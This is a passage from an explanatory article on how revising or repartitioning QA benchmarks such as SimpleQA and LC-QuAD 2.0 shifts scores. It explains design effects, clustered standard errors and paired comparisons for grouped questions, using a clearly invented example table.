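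Schwabe and colleagues also trained a small model to score how well a question matches its query. The new questions averaged 0.93 and the old ones 0.46. These averages are weaker evidence than the manual check, because the model was trained on GPT-4o's questions and was correct on only 66% of the original ones. More importantly, they didn't rerun any earlier question-answering system, so we don't know how published LC-QuAD 2.0 scores would change on the new questions. Each record contains both wordings, so anyone with a working system could run it on both.

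### Following a score through a revision

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA with 4,326 questions. Many were nearly the same, including 119 about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced the benchmark to 1,000 questions and published one model's score after each step. The table combines some of the steps:

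| Change | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original SimpleQA) | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove similar questions | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
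| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The first and last scores differ by only half a point because several larger changes nearly cancelled out. Accepting a range for numerical answers added 1.9 points without changing the set of questions, and removing easy questions then subtracted 2.8. The versions are not interchangeable, since another model could gain or lose several points overall depending on, for example, how it handles numbers.

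The selection also put some models at a disadvantage. When several questions had the same source, Haas and colleagues preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, and they used the same three models to pick difficult questions in later steps. These models' scores on the new version are therefore too low relative to other models' scores, and their successors may share some of the disadvantage. Choosing at random among similar questions would have avoided this but made the benchmark easier.

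### Why a group split makes scores less certain

A group split puts whole families of siblings in the test set, and seven related questions provide less information than seven unrelated ones.

Suppose every group has $m$ questions, the variance of the score on one question is $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between scores on two questions in the same group is $r$. The variance of a group's total is then

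$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, a term from survey research. It shows how much larger the variance is than it would be with unrelated questions. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

For 3,531 test questions in groups of seven with $r = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 6 \times 0.3 = 2.8$, so the effective sample size is 1,261. SplitQA + Decomp's test score of 34.2 would have a 95% confidence interval of 32.6 to 35.8 if all the questions were independent. With the correction for grouping, the interval is 31.6 to 36.8, about 1.7 times as wide.

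The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and correlations vary enormously between benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which has many variants of each mathematics problem, but only about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per rule, the average was 0.90. Correcting for this widened a typical interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. Here is what these correlations would mean for 3,531 questions in groups of seven and a score of 34.2:

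| Correlation | Where it comes from | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent questions | 3,531 | ±1.6 |
| 0.04 | SWE-bench Verified | 2,848 | ±1.7 |
| 0.3 | Assumption above | 1,261 | ±2.6 |
| 0.74 | GSM-Symbolic | 649 | ±3.6 |
| 0.90 | *DiagnosticIQ* | 552 | ±4.0 |

A result in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests that a correlation of 0.3 is at least realistic. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and accounting for the correlation between translations of the same problem made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Squaring that gives a design effect of about 3.5, so $r$ is about 0.28. Siblings in ComplexWebQuestions might be more or less alike than translations, and the correlation also depends on the system.

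Researchers who have a system's result on every question don't need to assume a correlation. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, which for a large test set is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}.$$

$d_c$ is the sum of the differences between the score on each question in group $c$ and the average score on the whole test set. These differences partly cancel out when right and wrong answers are mixed within groups, but they accumulate when a system tends to get whole groups right or wrong, which increases the standard error. Miller also suggests printing the number of groups next to the number of questions.

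The direct calculation also works when groups differ in size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the average group size a reasonable substitute for $m$, but using the average can overstate the effective sample size. For example, if half of the seeds for ComplexWebQuestions had produced only one question each, the average would still be about seven, but the effective sample size would be about 780 instead of 1,261.

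Clustered methods fail when there are very few groups to compare. When Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects, 95% intervals based on resampling whole projects contained the true score only 53% of the time. Estimating the correlation within groups from other data works better. On 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from ten templates, ordinary intervals contained the true score 54% of the time, and widening them with a correlation estimated from other problems raised this to 93%. The ComplexWebQuestions 1.1 test set has about 500 seeds, which is enough groups to use clustered methods directly.

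People who can't run every question should take one from each seed. At $r = 0.3$, 504 questions from different seeds give as much information as 504 independent questions, while the same number from 72 complete groups gives only as much as 180.

All these intervals estimate how a system would do on other questions like those in the benchmark. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, calls this *generalized accuracy* and distinguishes it from *benchmark accuracy*, the score on the test set's own questions. The choice of seeds adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, and the only source of error is that a model may answer the same question differently each time. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without much evidence that one is better in general.

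### An example table

Suppose the Orvania dataset has grown to 35,000 questions, seven from each of 5,000 seeds. Version 1.0 splits the questions at random, and version 1.1 keeps siblings together. Both test sets have 3,500 questions, but they come from about 2,600 seeds in version 1.0 and only 500 in version 1.1. The scores below are invented accuracies with 95% intervals, assuming $r = 0.3$. The makers removed no items, and the trained systems learned only from the training set of the version being tested.

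| System | Trained on the benchmark? | Origin of scores | Version 1.0 (superseded) | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Run on both versions | 40.2 ± 1.8 | 39.8 ± 2.7 |
| A | Yes | Rerun on both versions | 68.0 ± 1.7 | 51.0 ± 2.8 |
| B | Yes | Rerun on both versions | 64.5 ± 1.7 | 54.0 ± 2.8 |
| C | Yes | New system | not run | 56.0 ± 2.8 |
| D | Yes | Copied from its paper | 70.1 | not run |

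The control hardly changed, so the new questions are probably about as hard as the old ones. System D has the highest score in the table, but we can't tell where it would rank on version 1.1. System A scored almost as high on version 1.0 but fell behind System B on version 1.1.

The intervals for A and B on version 1.1 overlap, but this doesn't settle whether B is better. Both systems answered the same questions, and seeds that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends calculating the standard error of the difference:

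$$SE_{B-A} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

For grouped questions, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two systems' average scores on each seed. If $\rho$ is 0.5, B's three-point lead has an interval of 0.2 to 5.8 points, so B is probably better. Treating the scores as uncorrelated would widen the interval to −0.9 to 6.9 points.

Small leads often fail such checks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Four of the nine pairs were too close to separate when it treated questions as independent, and six when it grouped them by subject. The count depends on the grouping, and was five with narrower subjects and nine with difficulty levels. For a repartitioned benchmark, the seed is the obvious way to group questions because the split already uses it.

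*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that can do these calculations. The library resamples whole groups to find the interval for a score and can also correct for comparing many systems at once. It needs each system's result on every question, so researchers should publish those results along with the seed labels.
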